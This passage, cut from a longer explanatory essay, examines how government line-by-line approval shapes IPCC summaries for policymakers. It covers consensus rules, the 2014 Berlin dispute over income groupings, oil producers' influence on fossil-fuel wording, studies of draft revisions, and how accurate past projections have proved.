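| The summary omits the sentence | 3 | D refuses anything stronger, and the others prefer 3 to nothing |
| The summary prints the sentence and names the objectors in a footnote | 6, with no footnote needed | To keep its name out, each government would accept up to three points more than it likes, so D goes up to 6 |
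| The draft stands unless all four agree to change it | 8 | A and B have no reason to accept less |

The first result would be the same even if a hundred other governments agreed with A. D only has to be willing to see the sentence deleted, and does not have to persuade anyone that the evidence is weak.

The footnote helps only if the others are ready to use it and D minds being named. If D did not mind at all, it would never agree to more than 3, but the others could still publish a stronger sentence over its objection. They could also insist on 8 from the start and leave D in the footnote, because C would accept 8 to avoid being named. The IPCC's written rule on recording differences resembles this second default, but its usual practice is closer to the first.

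The third default would protect findings best, but it would also protect mistakes. If the authors overstated the evidence in a sentence of strength 10, A could keep it at that strength. Governments are unlikely to accept a rule that gives this much power to whoever writes the draft.

The example also leaves out disputes that a weaker sentence cannot settle. Sometimes A, B and C would rather have no sentence than a weak one that opponents could quote as the IPCC's view. In other disputes, the parties disagree about which facts to show, and no weaker version satisfies both sides, as happened with the country groups in Berlin.

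### Berlin, April 2014: grouping countries by income

Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris in December 2015. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission targets only for developed countries, and governments had not yet settled how far the new agreement would keep that division. The summary would therefore describe who caused emissions while governments were negotiating over who should cut them.

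The draft divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. It showed that upper-middle-income countries accounted for 75% of the rise in global emissions between 2000 and 2010, according to an Energy Daily report on an analysis by three of the authors. Emissions from rich countries had begun to level off.

China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and the Bahamas raised concerns in the plenary on the second day, and a contact group then met over several days. *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, Raman's account for the Third World Network, lists fifteen developing countries that objected and credits Malaysia and the Philippines with leading the criticism of the method. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, cites sources close to the talks who put Saudi Arabia at the centre, with others backing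 it. Both organisations had a view on the outcome, and different countries probably led on different arguments.

The objectors had several arguments:

- The authors assigned each country to one group on the basis of its income at a single date and kept it there for the whole period from 1970 to 2010, although some countries had become much richer in the meantime.
- Income does not show history. It leaves out the emissions that early industrialisers had already accumulated.
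- The underlying report also grouped countries by region, and in March, at the session on climate impacts in Yokohama, governments had replaced similar income categories with "developed" and "developing".
- Negotiators would use the categories to divide developing countries and to ask more of some of them.

The first argument has merit. A group defined by its members' current income will tend to include countries that have grown quickly, which partly explains why its past emissions climb steeply. A few large countries can also dominate a group's total. But the 75% figure describes something real about the countries concerned, and no climate agreement could ignore it.

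The authors defended grouping countries by income on scientific grounds. They said that researchers commonly use income and that it explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. They also argued that four income groups kept similar countries together and made differences visible. Dividing countries into only developed and developing would have hidden how little the poorest ones emit.

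The fourth argument was political, and the other side gave it some support. Raman reports that some developed countries called the data the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations. The EU, the United States and others insisted that the categories were sound science, not politics, but if the quotation is accurate, at least some of them also had a use for the categories in the negotiations.

Several compromises failed. The objectors rejected a Swedish proposal for a footnote because it did not deal with the method, and they rejected a Dutch rewording that kept the income groups. On the last day of the contact group's talks, the authors offered four groups that largely matched the old ones but used the word "income" only in a footnote on method. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the Working Group, told the plenary that there was no consensus and proposed that the contact group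 delete the figures.

Four figures were deleted, three that used income groups and one that showed emissions by region, although some of the objectors had recommended grouping by region as the IPCC's usual practice. The group could not agree on replacement text either, so it removed two paragraphs and part of a third. Some governments then wanted to keep at least the references to the relevant chapters of the underlying report, but China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and the references were deleted too. Germany asked to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which said that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, but got no agreement.

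With the deletions, the objectors also lost a distinction between emissions produced in a country and emissions caused by what its people consume. Counting by consumption generally shifts responsibility towards rich countries that import manufactured goods, which many developing countries would have welcomed. Developing countries were divided, and Madagascar, Saint Lucia and Mexico were among the governments that expressed concern about the decision to delete.

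A threat to name the objectors in a footnote would probably not have worked here. A footnote isolates a government when it is the only one named, but this one would have listed a large bloc whose members objected openly. Twelve developing countries later recorded reservations about the income categories that remained in the underlying report and its technical summary, which the session could not edit.

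In a separate passage, the draft gave "total climate finance" as 343 to 385 billion dollars a year. Venezuela wanted to delete the sentence because governments had no agreed definition of climate finance, and the Maldives and Saudi Arabia called the use of this definition prescriptive. A large official total could have helped rich countries argue that they were already paying a lot. The authors dropped the label, described which flows the studies had counted and kept the figures. They also kept an estimate that 35 to 49 billion dollars a year of public money had reached developing countries, although Venezuela wanted no numbers there.

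Developing countries wanted the summary to call the UN climate convention the "primary" forum for dealing with climate change, but the United States refused because other bodies also had a role. A contact group settled on "the main multilateral forum" and cut the section on international cooperation from eight long paragraphs to six short ones. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to write the section, complained in an open letter that almost 75% of the text had been cut within two hours because governments would approve only what made none of them uncomfortable.

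### The authors' verdicts

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by authors of the report, who disagreed about what had gone wrong.

David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi published some of the deleted material and argued that it mattered. Victor, a professor of international relations, said that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review, as Pidcock (2014) reports in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. He would have preferred to separate diplomats from scientists more firmly, but he did not expect governments to allow it. He advised people to look to national assessments for the most controversial subjects.

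In *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha called the charge of government overreach misleadingly simple. They focused on how countries are grouped. Figures for a group can be correct while the choice of group favours one side, and the result changes with the date used to sort the countries. According to a summary of the paper by Kartha's institute, they thought that approval gives governments a measure of ownership, and that insulating the process further from governments would probably make the assessment summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier.

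Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who ran the Working Group's support unit, defended the published summary as scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the underlying report. Edenhofer denied that it had become a summary by policymakers. He and Minx attributed the difficulty to the way any assessment of policy mixes facts and values, and they wanted future reports to set out different political perspectives openly. Otherwise, they thought, reports would be more sanitised and less useful to governments.

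Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped. He told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the fight over country data. But Hughes quotes government comments on the final draft that argued over historical responsibility, and one that asked which countries belonged in each income group. Governments had also fought over income categories in Yokohama, but that session ended barely a week before Berlin, which left the authors little time to prepare an alternative. Earlier talks might have produced several groupings side by side, so that no single one appeared to be the IPCC's view. They would not have removed the conflict over who should cut emissions, and a government determined to keep the figures out would still have had the advantage, because text that governments don't agree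 on is left out.

Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016), a group that included Stavins and Edenhofer, acknowledged that the IPCC creates difficulties for its authors that no other review body does. They still considered it important as the most visible line of communication between scholars and policymakers.

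## Oil producers and the fossil-fuel wording of climate summaries

The Berlin dispute was about how a summary groups countries. Oil exporters have argued for much longer about what climate summaries imply for oil, and six meetings between 1995 and 2023 show what they achieved. The evidence is uneven. It includes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the plenaries, claims that delegates made anonymously to journalists, and journalists' comparisons of drafts with published texts. The comparisons can show that a sentence changed, but not who changed it. The Bulletin had sponsors on both sides in 2018, when its final issue on that year's session listed the European Union and Saudi Arabia as sustaining donors.

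### Madrid 1995 and Brussels 2007: how certain to sound

In Madrid in November 1995, Working Group I considered a draft that called the human influence on the climate "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait argued that the evidence was too uncertain to support that word. Delegates and authors tried several adjectives before settling on "discernible", which is weaker because an influence can be detectable without being large. But the signal was only just emerging from natural variation, so "discernible" was arguably more accurate, and the finding of a human influence remained.

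The dispute over the underlying report lasted longer. After the session Benjamin Santer, the American climate scientist who led the chapter on detecting human influence, revised the chapter and removed several passages that stressed doubt, including a statement that none of the studies cited had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases caused the observed changes. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, charged in the *Wall Street Journal* that someone had altered the chapter after the scientists had accepted it.

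Santer and about forty colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules required authors to respond to comments from reviewers and governments, including those made in Madrid, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Seitz was right that the text had changed late and that readers could not easily see why. But he offered no evidence that politicians had dictated the changes, and the governments that had pressed hardest in Madrid wanted the text to express more doubt.

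Working Group II's draft, debated in Brussels in April 2007, expressed "very high confidence", which then meant at least nine chances in ten, that climate change was affecting many natural systems on all continents and in most oceans. According to news reports, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to lower the rating and some authors protested. The published headline has no rating, so a reader of the headline alone cannot tell how strong the evidence was. The evidence had not become weaker, since the summary still gives "very high confidence" further down to the effect of warming on land plants and animals.

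IPCC leaders have since defended the ratings more firmly. In 2023, Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label and India asked to delete the sentence. The chair, Hoesung Lee, told them that the authors decide on such qualifiers, and the sentence stayed.

### Incheon, October 2018

The IPCC met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve a report on global warming of 1.5°C that the Paris climate conference had requested. Before the session, Rappler quoted an unnamed author of the report as saying that Saudi Arabia had threatened to be "obstructionist". The main source on the session is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018).

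Saudi Arabia first asked for a paragraph in the introduction on gaps in the research. The EU replied that such a general qualifier would be unusual, and Saint Lucia pointed out that the authors had surveyed 6,000 studies. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of Working Group III, offered a single sentence saying that each section identifies its own knowledge gaps, and the plenary accepted it.

The hardest dispute was over the draft's comparison of countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement with what it would take to keep warming below 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, argued that the comparison was outside the report's mandate and policy-prescriptive, and that some pledges were conditional on support from other countries. The EU answered that the outline governments had agreed in 2016 called for this kind of assessment, and Trinidad and Tobago and other small island states called the comparison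 critically important.

A contact group removed the official name of the pledges but kept a reference to the Paris Agreement. On the final day Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador opposed even that reference, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, the Marshall Islands, Grenada, Belgium and France wanted the pledges named again. Skea reminded delegates that the rules let governments have their differing views recorded. He judged that most delegates supported the contact group's text and proposed accepting it.

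Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. In AFP's *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (2018), a participant calls it "a game of chicken" and says Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when the meeting was about to record it in a footnote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin instead reports that Saudi Arabia and Egypt asked to have their opposition recorded in the report of the meeting. Both accounts could be true if Saudi Arabia gave up an objection that would have appeared under its name in the summary and moved it to the meeting report, which few people read.

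Saudi Arabia spent much of the last day getting the wording for the national pledges changed. The published summary calls them "current nationally stated mitigation ambitions as submitted under the Paris Agreement" but still concludes that they would not limit warming to 1.5°C.

The draft said that investment in low-carbon energy and energy efficiency would double, and that investment in extracting and converting fossil fuels would fall by about 25% over two decades. A huddle removed both statements. The published paragraph gives only the total investment in the energy system, about 2.4 trillion dollars a year between 2016 and 2035. The Bulletin does not name the governments that asked for the change, so it is unclear whether an oil producer was responsible.

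### Katowice, December 2018

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, and scientists and campaigners criticised the Saudi government. According to *COP24 Summit* (Sinha, 2018), the government replied that it appreciated the IPCC's work but that there were "gaps" in the science of the 1.5°C target and a need for "further research".

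This argument had won a single sentence in Incheon. It did better in Katowice because the setting was different. In Incheon, the authors could answer that the text already mentioned a particular gap, and the chair could threaten a footnote. The climate conference also decides by consensus, but its delegates were deciding how warmly to receive a finished report, not checking sentences against evidence, and four governments were enough to block the warmer verb.

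### Working Group III, spring 2022

Delegates negotiated the next summary on cutting emissions in an online session that began on 21 March 2022 and ended two and a half days late. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022) describes extremely slow progress. Halfway through, delegates had approved 3% of the text, compared with 22% and 10% at the same stage for the other two Working Groups. With one scheduled day left, they had completed less than a fifth. Saudi Arabia opposed a rule that would have let observer organisations take part in the negotiations. In the end, observers could attend contact groups only if no government objected, and they could not speak.

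Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* is based on sources close to the talks and on a comparison of the published summary with a draft dated 16 March. The comparison shows a clear shift:

- Passages on moving away from coal, oil and gas now referred to "unabated" fossil fuels.
- The summary named fossil fuels with carbon capture and storage as one way to cut emissions.
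- It gained a whole section on carbon capture, which says that the technology "could allow fossil fuels to be used longer".
- The warnings about the risks and feasibility of removing carbon dioxide from the air became milder.

The word "unabated" changes the meaning of a sentence about fossil fuels, because cutting unabated coal still allows burning coal if its emissions are captured. A footnote sets a demanding standard for abatement, such as capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide, but few people who quote the summary will have read the footnote.

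Unnamed sources alleged that Saudi Arabia was behind these changes. The allegation is plausible because the country had publicly argued for the same technologies and did so again in 2023. But many governments were adding material, and the summary grew by 22 pages in the process. Teresa Anderson of the charity ActionAid told Climate Home News that the United States had been silent on carbon capture and seemed happy "to let Saudi Arabia be the bad guys". In the earlier written review, Norway had asked the authors to put fewer limits on the role of carbon capture.

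IISD (2022) noted that carbon dioxide removal was more prominent than in any earlier Working Group III report, but lobbying does not fully explain this. In the 2018 summary, every pathway limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (temporarily exceeding the limit) already relied on removing 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. The longer governments delayed cutting emissions, the more the models depended on later removal.

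The session also deleted a figure from the summary for reasons unrelated to oil. The figure showed that developing countries needed four to seven times more yearly investment in cutting emissions. According to Climate Home News, the United States opposed separating developed and developing countries in the figure, while China insisted on it. As in Berlin, the figure remained in the underlying report.

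### Interlaken, March 2023

In Interlaken, Switzerland, governments approved the synthesis report that closed the sixth assessment. The draft summary took most of its text, often word for word, from summaries they had already approved. This favored any delegation that could point to earlier wording. The wording that oil producers had gained in 2022 was now approved language, and Saudi Arabia asked the authors to keep it.

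The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes the main clash, which was over a paragraph on the falling cost of ways to cut emissions. Denmark, supported by the United Kingdom, Luxembourg and Sweden, wanted the paragraph to include figures for solar power, wind power and batteries. The Bahamas asked the authors to make clear that carbon capture was not getting cheaper in the same way. Saudi Arabia wanted to highlight carbon removal and other technologies that it called "in fact unavoidable".

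On Saturday evening Denmark, with Norway and Germany, asked to add that in many parts of the world solar and wind power now cost less than fossil-fuel energy. Germany stressed how important the sentence was, and Finland said fossil fuels were the root cause of the problem. Saudi Arabia objected strongly. The authors instead proposed saying that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than changing to low-emission ones. India and Brazil complained that this wording favoured developed countries because it ignored feasibility, but the plenary approved it.

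Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* repeats an Axios account in which the clear sentence "became" the vague one. That is misleading about the order of events, because delegates proposed the clear sentence from the floor, late in the session, and failed to get it in. Saudi Arabia prevented an addition, which is easier than securing a deletion. The Danish wording was accurate, however, and the longer synthesis report makes the same point about electricity from solar and wind.

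Press reports of the session were bleaker than the observer's record supports. Millan and Roston drew on that record for their Bloomberg article, *How China, US, Norway Played Down a Critical UN Climate Document*, and named four governments as having significantly altered the summary.

| Government | What Millan and Roston reported | What the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Opposed a sentence calling fossil fuels the "root cause" of climate change | Finland made this remark while speaking for the sentence on solar and wind costs, which is the sentence Saudi Arabia opposed |
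| China | Had cuts of 60% in greenhouse gases and 65% in carbon dioxide by 2035 deleted from the text and put in a chart | Tanzania first proposed moving the numbers out of the text. China backed this and later tried to delete the 2035 figures, but then proposed a table with all of them, which the authors accepted |
| United States | Opposed a sentence linking the speed of emissions cuts to technology transfer | The same. The authors also declined to add it, because other paragraphs covered the point |
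| Norway | Forced a change from "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts to "strong" ones | The wording changed, but no country is named |

The Norwegian Environment Agency told Millan and Roston that Norway had supported stressing the urgency but agreed that other parts of the document already did so. The Bulletin's account is consistent with this, since the authors put "deep, rapid and sustained" into several other passages during the same week. Norway also joined Germany in asking for more on the limits of carbon capture, and described using less fossil fuel as the main route to net zero. Although Norway is a large oil and gas producer, in this session it mostly sided with its neighbours rather than with Saudi Arabia.

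China's table may even have helped readers notice the 2035 figures. The plenary had been arguing over whether those figures could stay in a footnote, and a table directly under the paragraph is harder to overlook than one.

Some other claims about Interlaken depend on a draft leaked in 2021. Inside Climate News cites Michael Thomas, who writes a climate newsletter and compared that draft with the 2023 summary. He found that a sentence on the benefits of plant-based diets and a reference to "vested interests" had disappeared, and he attributed the loss of the passages on meat to Brazil and Argentina. But nearly two years of drafting separated the two texts, and authors also cut sentences to save space, so the comparison alone cannot show which government or meeting was responsible.

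### Bargaining over carbon capture

The clearest case of trading in these records is an exchange over carbon removal in Interlaken. Germany, supported by Mexico and France, wanted the paragraph on the hardest-to-eliminate emissions to explain how feasible removal is and how little of it exists. Saudi Arabia replied that it would require similar language on the feasibility of solar and other renewables elsewhere in the report if the paragraph mentioned barriers to removal, and it later repeated the warning. The Netherlands, supported by Japan, said this was the wrong place to discuss the risks, and the authors pointed out that another paragraph already covered them. The plenary approved the paragraph without the German addition.

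Germany and Norway obtained a footnote about the limits of carbon capture. The authors proposed using one sentence from the 2022 summary, but Saudi Arabia insisted that any extra context include the benefits and asked for the whole paragraph. France accepted this as a compromise. According to Climate Home News' *Governments battle over carbon removal and renewables in IPCC report*, the footnote describes the technology as mature in gas processing and enhanced oil recovery but less so in power, cement and chemicals, and lists technological, economic, institutional, environmental and social barriers. The compromise included facts both sides wanted, making the footnote longer and more informative than either would have written.

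Saudi Arabia also had the words "without additional abatement" added to a headline finding that emissions from existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming reaches that level. The same revision dropped a comparison with 2°C. Luxembourg asked why, and China, often cast as a Saudi ally, opposed the deletion. The authors answered that the comparison would need its own sentence, and it remained in a paragraph lower down.

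### Pressure from European and island states

European governments also tried to choose which facts a summary would contain. Germany asked the authors in Incheon to remove a list of low-carbon energy sources that included nuclear power and fossil fuels with carbon capture, but Saudi Arabia, the United States and Japan objected. Germany, France, Canada, Grenada and others wanted to restore a passage on the falling share of coal, while Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan, Estonia and the United States opposed singling out one fuel. The final paragraph covers coal, gas, renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuels with carbon capture.

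In Interlaken, France proposed a figure showing the causal chain from emissions to warming. About fifteen governments supported it, including Canada, Japan, Togo, Tunisia and the United States. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and India suggested a figure on historical and regional emissions instead. Delegates met in a small group but failed to agree, and the summary contains neither figure.

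Small island states have mostly pressed for stronger statements about harm. Saint Kitts and Nevis, supported by Trinidad and Tobago, got a mention of losses beyond the limits of adaptation into a headline of the 2018 summary. It was less successful in keeping the focus on pathways that barely exceed 1.5°C, and in one paragraph Saudi Arabia's call to refer to all pathways prevailed. In 2022 Antigua and Barbuda wanted to remove the 1.5°C label from scenarios that substantially exceed that level for decades.

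Delegations on all sides have called wording, or changes to it, policy-prescriptive, so the charge mostly indicates what a delegation dislikes. Saudi Arabia made it in 2018 against naming the national pledges, and Germany made it in 2023 against the words "without additional abatement". In discussion of another paragraph, New Zealand and the Netherlands argued that deleting a sentence on carbon removal would itself be prescriptive, because governments had to address the subject somewhere.

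### Does the evidence support the oil producers' case?

As stated, the Saudi position over these sessions is reasonable. Saudi Arabia argues that a summary should cover every technology that cuts emissions without favouring one, avoid telling governments which policies to adopt, and include the costs of the transition, especially for countries that depend on selling fossil fuels.

Some of the oil producers' arguments are well supported by the underlying reports. Net-negative emissions require carbon dioxide removal almost by definition, since they mean taking more carbon dioxide out of the air than people put in. At the Incheon meeting, Saudi Arabia and others asked for cost information that was in the underlying report but missing from the draft, and the authors added two paragraphs. According to one, the average cost of cutting the last and most expensive tonne is three to four times higher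 for limiting warming to 1.5°C than to 2°C. Saudi Arabia was also right that estimates of how many species would lose their range came from a single study, and this is now stated in a footnote to the summary. The 2018 summary also acknowledges the risks for regions that depend heavily on fossil fuels for income and jobs, and mentions diversifying their economies as a response.

The argument for treating all technologies alike is much weaker, because the models use them in different amounts. In the 2018 summary's pathways for 1.5°C, renewables supply 70–85% of the world's electricity in 2050, gas with carbon capture supplies about 8%, and coal falls close to zero. The final paragraph lists all the options side by side, which would be inaccurate without such numbers, but it kept them.

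Carbon capture offers even less to a country whose main export is oil. According to the 2022 summary, pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot cut the use of coal by about 95%, oil by 60% and gas by 45% between 2019 and 2050. For fuel burned without carbon capture, the cuts are about 100%, 60% and 70%. Carbon capture therefore preserves some coal use and a good deal of gas use, but does not change the figure for oil. Most oil goes into vehicles, ships and aircraft, where capturing the exhaust costs too much. The summary also says that carbon capture is growing far more slowly than these pathways assume.

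The repeated references to carbon capture are not false, and the authors could hardly have refused them as unsupported. But they suggest a larger future for fossil fuels than the summary's own numbers allow, and an oil exporter can use that impression in later negotiations even when the numbers are printed a few pages away. The wording on solar and wind had a similar weakness after Interlaken, but Denmark and a group of mostly European governments partly made up for it. They asked for a later paragraph to include wording from 2022 on the affordability and availability of renewable energy, and the authors agreed over objections from Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

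## How much government approval changes the science

Records of disputes, such as those over oil, leave out the many sentences that governments approve without argument. To see the overall effect, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the full text of the drafts that governments received for written comment with the versions they approved. The study covered all eight summaries from the fourth (2007) and fifth (2013–14) assessments.

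### Longer texts with a few deep cuts

All eight summaries grew, by amounts ranging from 17% for Working Group II's 2007 summary on impacts to 53% for Working Group III's 2007 summary on cutting emissions. In the fifth assessment, the average summary grew from 8,309 words to 10,518, not counting figures and tables.

Some text was also cut, which these totals do not show. In six of the summaries, 7 to 17 words were cut for every 100 added. The number was 47 in the summary debated in Brussels in 2007 and 33 in the one debated in Berlin in 2014, and both sessions were unusually tense. Mach and colleagues do not assume that the tension caused the cuts. The summary authors may already have rewritten these two drafts heavily after the written comments, which would have left delegates with an unfamiliar text and worsened the mood.

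Mach and colleagues also measured nine politically sensitive passages from the fifth assessment:

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Working Group I | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming, or "hiatus" | Working Group I | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Working Group I | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Working Group II | 113 | 259 |
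| Transformation (fundamental change in response to climate change) | Working Group II | 163 | 153 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Working Group II | 445 | 593 |
| Approaches to cutting emissions, including ethics | Working Group III | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Working Group III | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change | Synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

Six of the nine passages grew, and Mach and colleagues suggest that sensitive text may often expand more than the rest. But together the nine passages grew by only about 3%, from 2,796 to 2,885 words, because the losses in the last two rows cancelled nearly all the gains. The four summaries grew by 20% to 35%.

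The two boxes were both about the kind of climate change that the UN climate convention aims to prevent. Governments approved a longer version of one in Yokohama in March 2014 and deleted the other about seven months later. Governments therefore do not always delete text on a sensitive subject, and Mach and colleagues think that much depends on how the chair manages the session.

Government review had a mixed effect on clarity. Four of the summaries became easier to read by the Flesch score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences, and four did not. Most of the summaries linked their ideas more explicitly after the review. Their main weakness compared with professionally edited World Bank summaries was abstract jargon.

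### 886 revisions to one summary

For Working Group II's 2014 summary, Mach and colleagues also had the draft its authors prepared after the written comments, so they could count the revisions made before and during the plenary separately. Of the 886 revisions, the summary's authors made 598 before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it.

Mach assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven, and Freeman checked the assignments. Clarity and scientific rigour together made up 38% of the purposes before the plenary and 23% during it, while policy relevance and fuller examples together rose from 14% to 30%. The plenary made a third of the revisions but accounted for 46% of the added length.

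The list includes emphasis, balance and the degree of qualification, but the counts do not show whether a statement became stronger or weaker. Adding a caveat and deleting one would both count as changes to the degree of qualification. A revision can also improve a text in one respect and weaken it in another. The Berlin rewording that made the acceleration of emissions hard to notice was accurate and could have passed as more rigorous.

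Three of the four researchers, Mach, Mastrandrea and Field, had helped edit the report whose revisions they classified, and Field had co-chaired the Working Group. They knew why changes had been made, which an outsider would have had to guess, but they were also judging their own work. In the Inside Climate News article *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the approval process "a little jewel".

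Gabriel Chan, who took part in the Working Group III report, told the same outlet that the results matched his experience, but noted that the study had not examined how well the approved summaries represent the full reports. This is a serious gap because a summary can become longer and clearer while still omitting something the full report treats as important.

### What authors leave out in advance

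Comparing drafts also misses any sentence that authors dropped during earlier reviews to avoid an objection. Authors who expect an objection can also prepare a better defence. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC's reports, describes how one 2013 chapter's authors learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked its focus on cumulative emissions. They worked on the chapter sentence by sentence so that it would withstand objections. In the plenary, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil still opposed the references to cumulative emissions. Critics complained that one figure focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. According to reports from the meeting, the passage on cumulative emissions was the last part of the summary to be approved. The finding stayed in, but the passage had almost doubled in length.

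The need for later government approval can even influence who writes a report. A contributor to one IPCC report explains in Anthropology News that choosing authors from many countries helps smooth approval, especially when the authors know policymakers at home.

Evidence of what authors leave out comes from scientists' own accounts, two of which Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues quote in *Climate change prediction* (2013). Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than those in the IPCC report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two assessments, said that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He attributed this partly to the attacks on Benjamin Santer after the 1995 report, which had made other authors more careful. Both men were describing a fear of losing credibility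 in public, and neither blamed government delegations.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues use these interviews in a broader argument that climate scientists tend to understate the danger, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Conventional statistics add to this tendency, because a test at the 95% level protects researchers much better against reporting an effect that does not exist than against missing a real one.

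Scientists also remember the criticism that follows a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

The most important example in the IPCC's own work is the sea-level projection of 2007. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The authors considered presenting their figures as a probable lower bound, among other options, but decided to assume that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant. They published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Several estimates published soon afterwards were higher,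 some as high as two metres. Some of the 2007 authors say their decision was the best possible with the evidence they had. Michael Oppenheimer, one of Brysse's co-authors, had publicly criticised it.

Brysse and colleagues also compared older projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated, and no IPCC projection included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

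This evidence is limited because the studies that Brysse and colleagues cite cover only a few variables over short periods, and several use the same data. The temperature results were also less one-sided, since one of the studies found that the IPCC's first report had projected too much warming.

Even if the bias exists, governments may not be the cause. Brysse and colleagues found similar caution among geologists in the 1980s, many of whom resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, though no industry or government had a stake in that question. They conclude that political pressure on climate scientists pushes in the same direction as the scientists' own habits. The two are hard to separate, because a cautious sentence in a draft may come from professional habit or from a wish to avoid trouble with delegates.

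### How the projections turned out

Later tests are more favourable to the IPCC's temperature projections. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections with the observed warming up to 2017. Ten matched it within the margin of error, four were too warm and three were too cool. Some had used a good climate model but wrong assumptions about future emissions. When the paper corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched. The projections from the first three IPCC reports matched both before and after the correction.

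The record on sea level is less clear. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* calls the projection remarkably accurate, but also reports that the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. The IPCC must therefore have overestimated the other contributions by a total of about a centimetre, and its projection was close partly because these errors offset each other.

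More recent projections have done well so far. Slangen and Palmer (2024) found the fifth assessment's projections from 2007 onwards "highly consistent" with observations. Camargo reports in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* that regional projections agreed with observations within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean's area. Projections of the rise caused by added water tended to be too high, the opposite of the 1996 error.

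Nobody can yet check the high-end sea-level estimates for 2100. A database of sea-level projections compiled by Garner and colleagues in 2018 shows that the upper estimates in individual studies are often higher than the IPCC's upper bounds. Grinsted and Christensen (2020) likewise note in *The transient sensitivity of sea level rise* that some studies expect considerably more than the roughly 1.1 metres that recent IPCC reports treat as the likely limit for this century. Part of the gap may exist because studies differ in the percentile they report as an upper bound, but the IPCC may still be understating the worst case.

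On this evidence, the IPCC's central projections were about right for temperature and slightly low or about right for sea level. None of these tests shows a government pushing a projection down. Experts produce the projections in the chapters, which governments do not edit, so a cautious projection would be better evidence of caution among the authors than of pressure from delegations.

### The case for approval

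The main argument for approval is that a government cannot easily dismiss a finding it has agreed to. Mach and colleagues add that approval gives the summary more influence than the underlying report and the research behind it.

The IPCC has been useful to governments negotiating treaties. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes how the IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common understanding of the science and served as the basis for negotiating the UN climate convention. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* notes that the IPCC's work also underpinned the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But governments might have relied on good science without approving it line by line, so these treaties don't show that approval made the IPCC useful.

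A Dutch court case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of government approval. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, for the state to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The order relied on a 2007 IPCC finding that developed countries needed to cut by 25–40%. That range came from a chapter of the underlying report, which governments had accepted but not approved line by line. The judges also gave weight to the fact that governments had repeated the range at later climate conferences, so the endorsement that mattered to them did not have to come from such approval.

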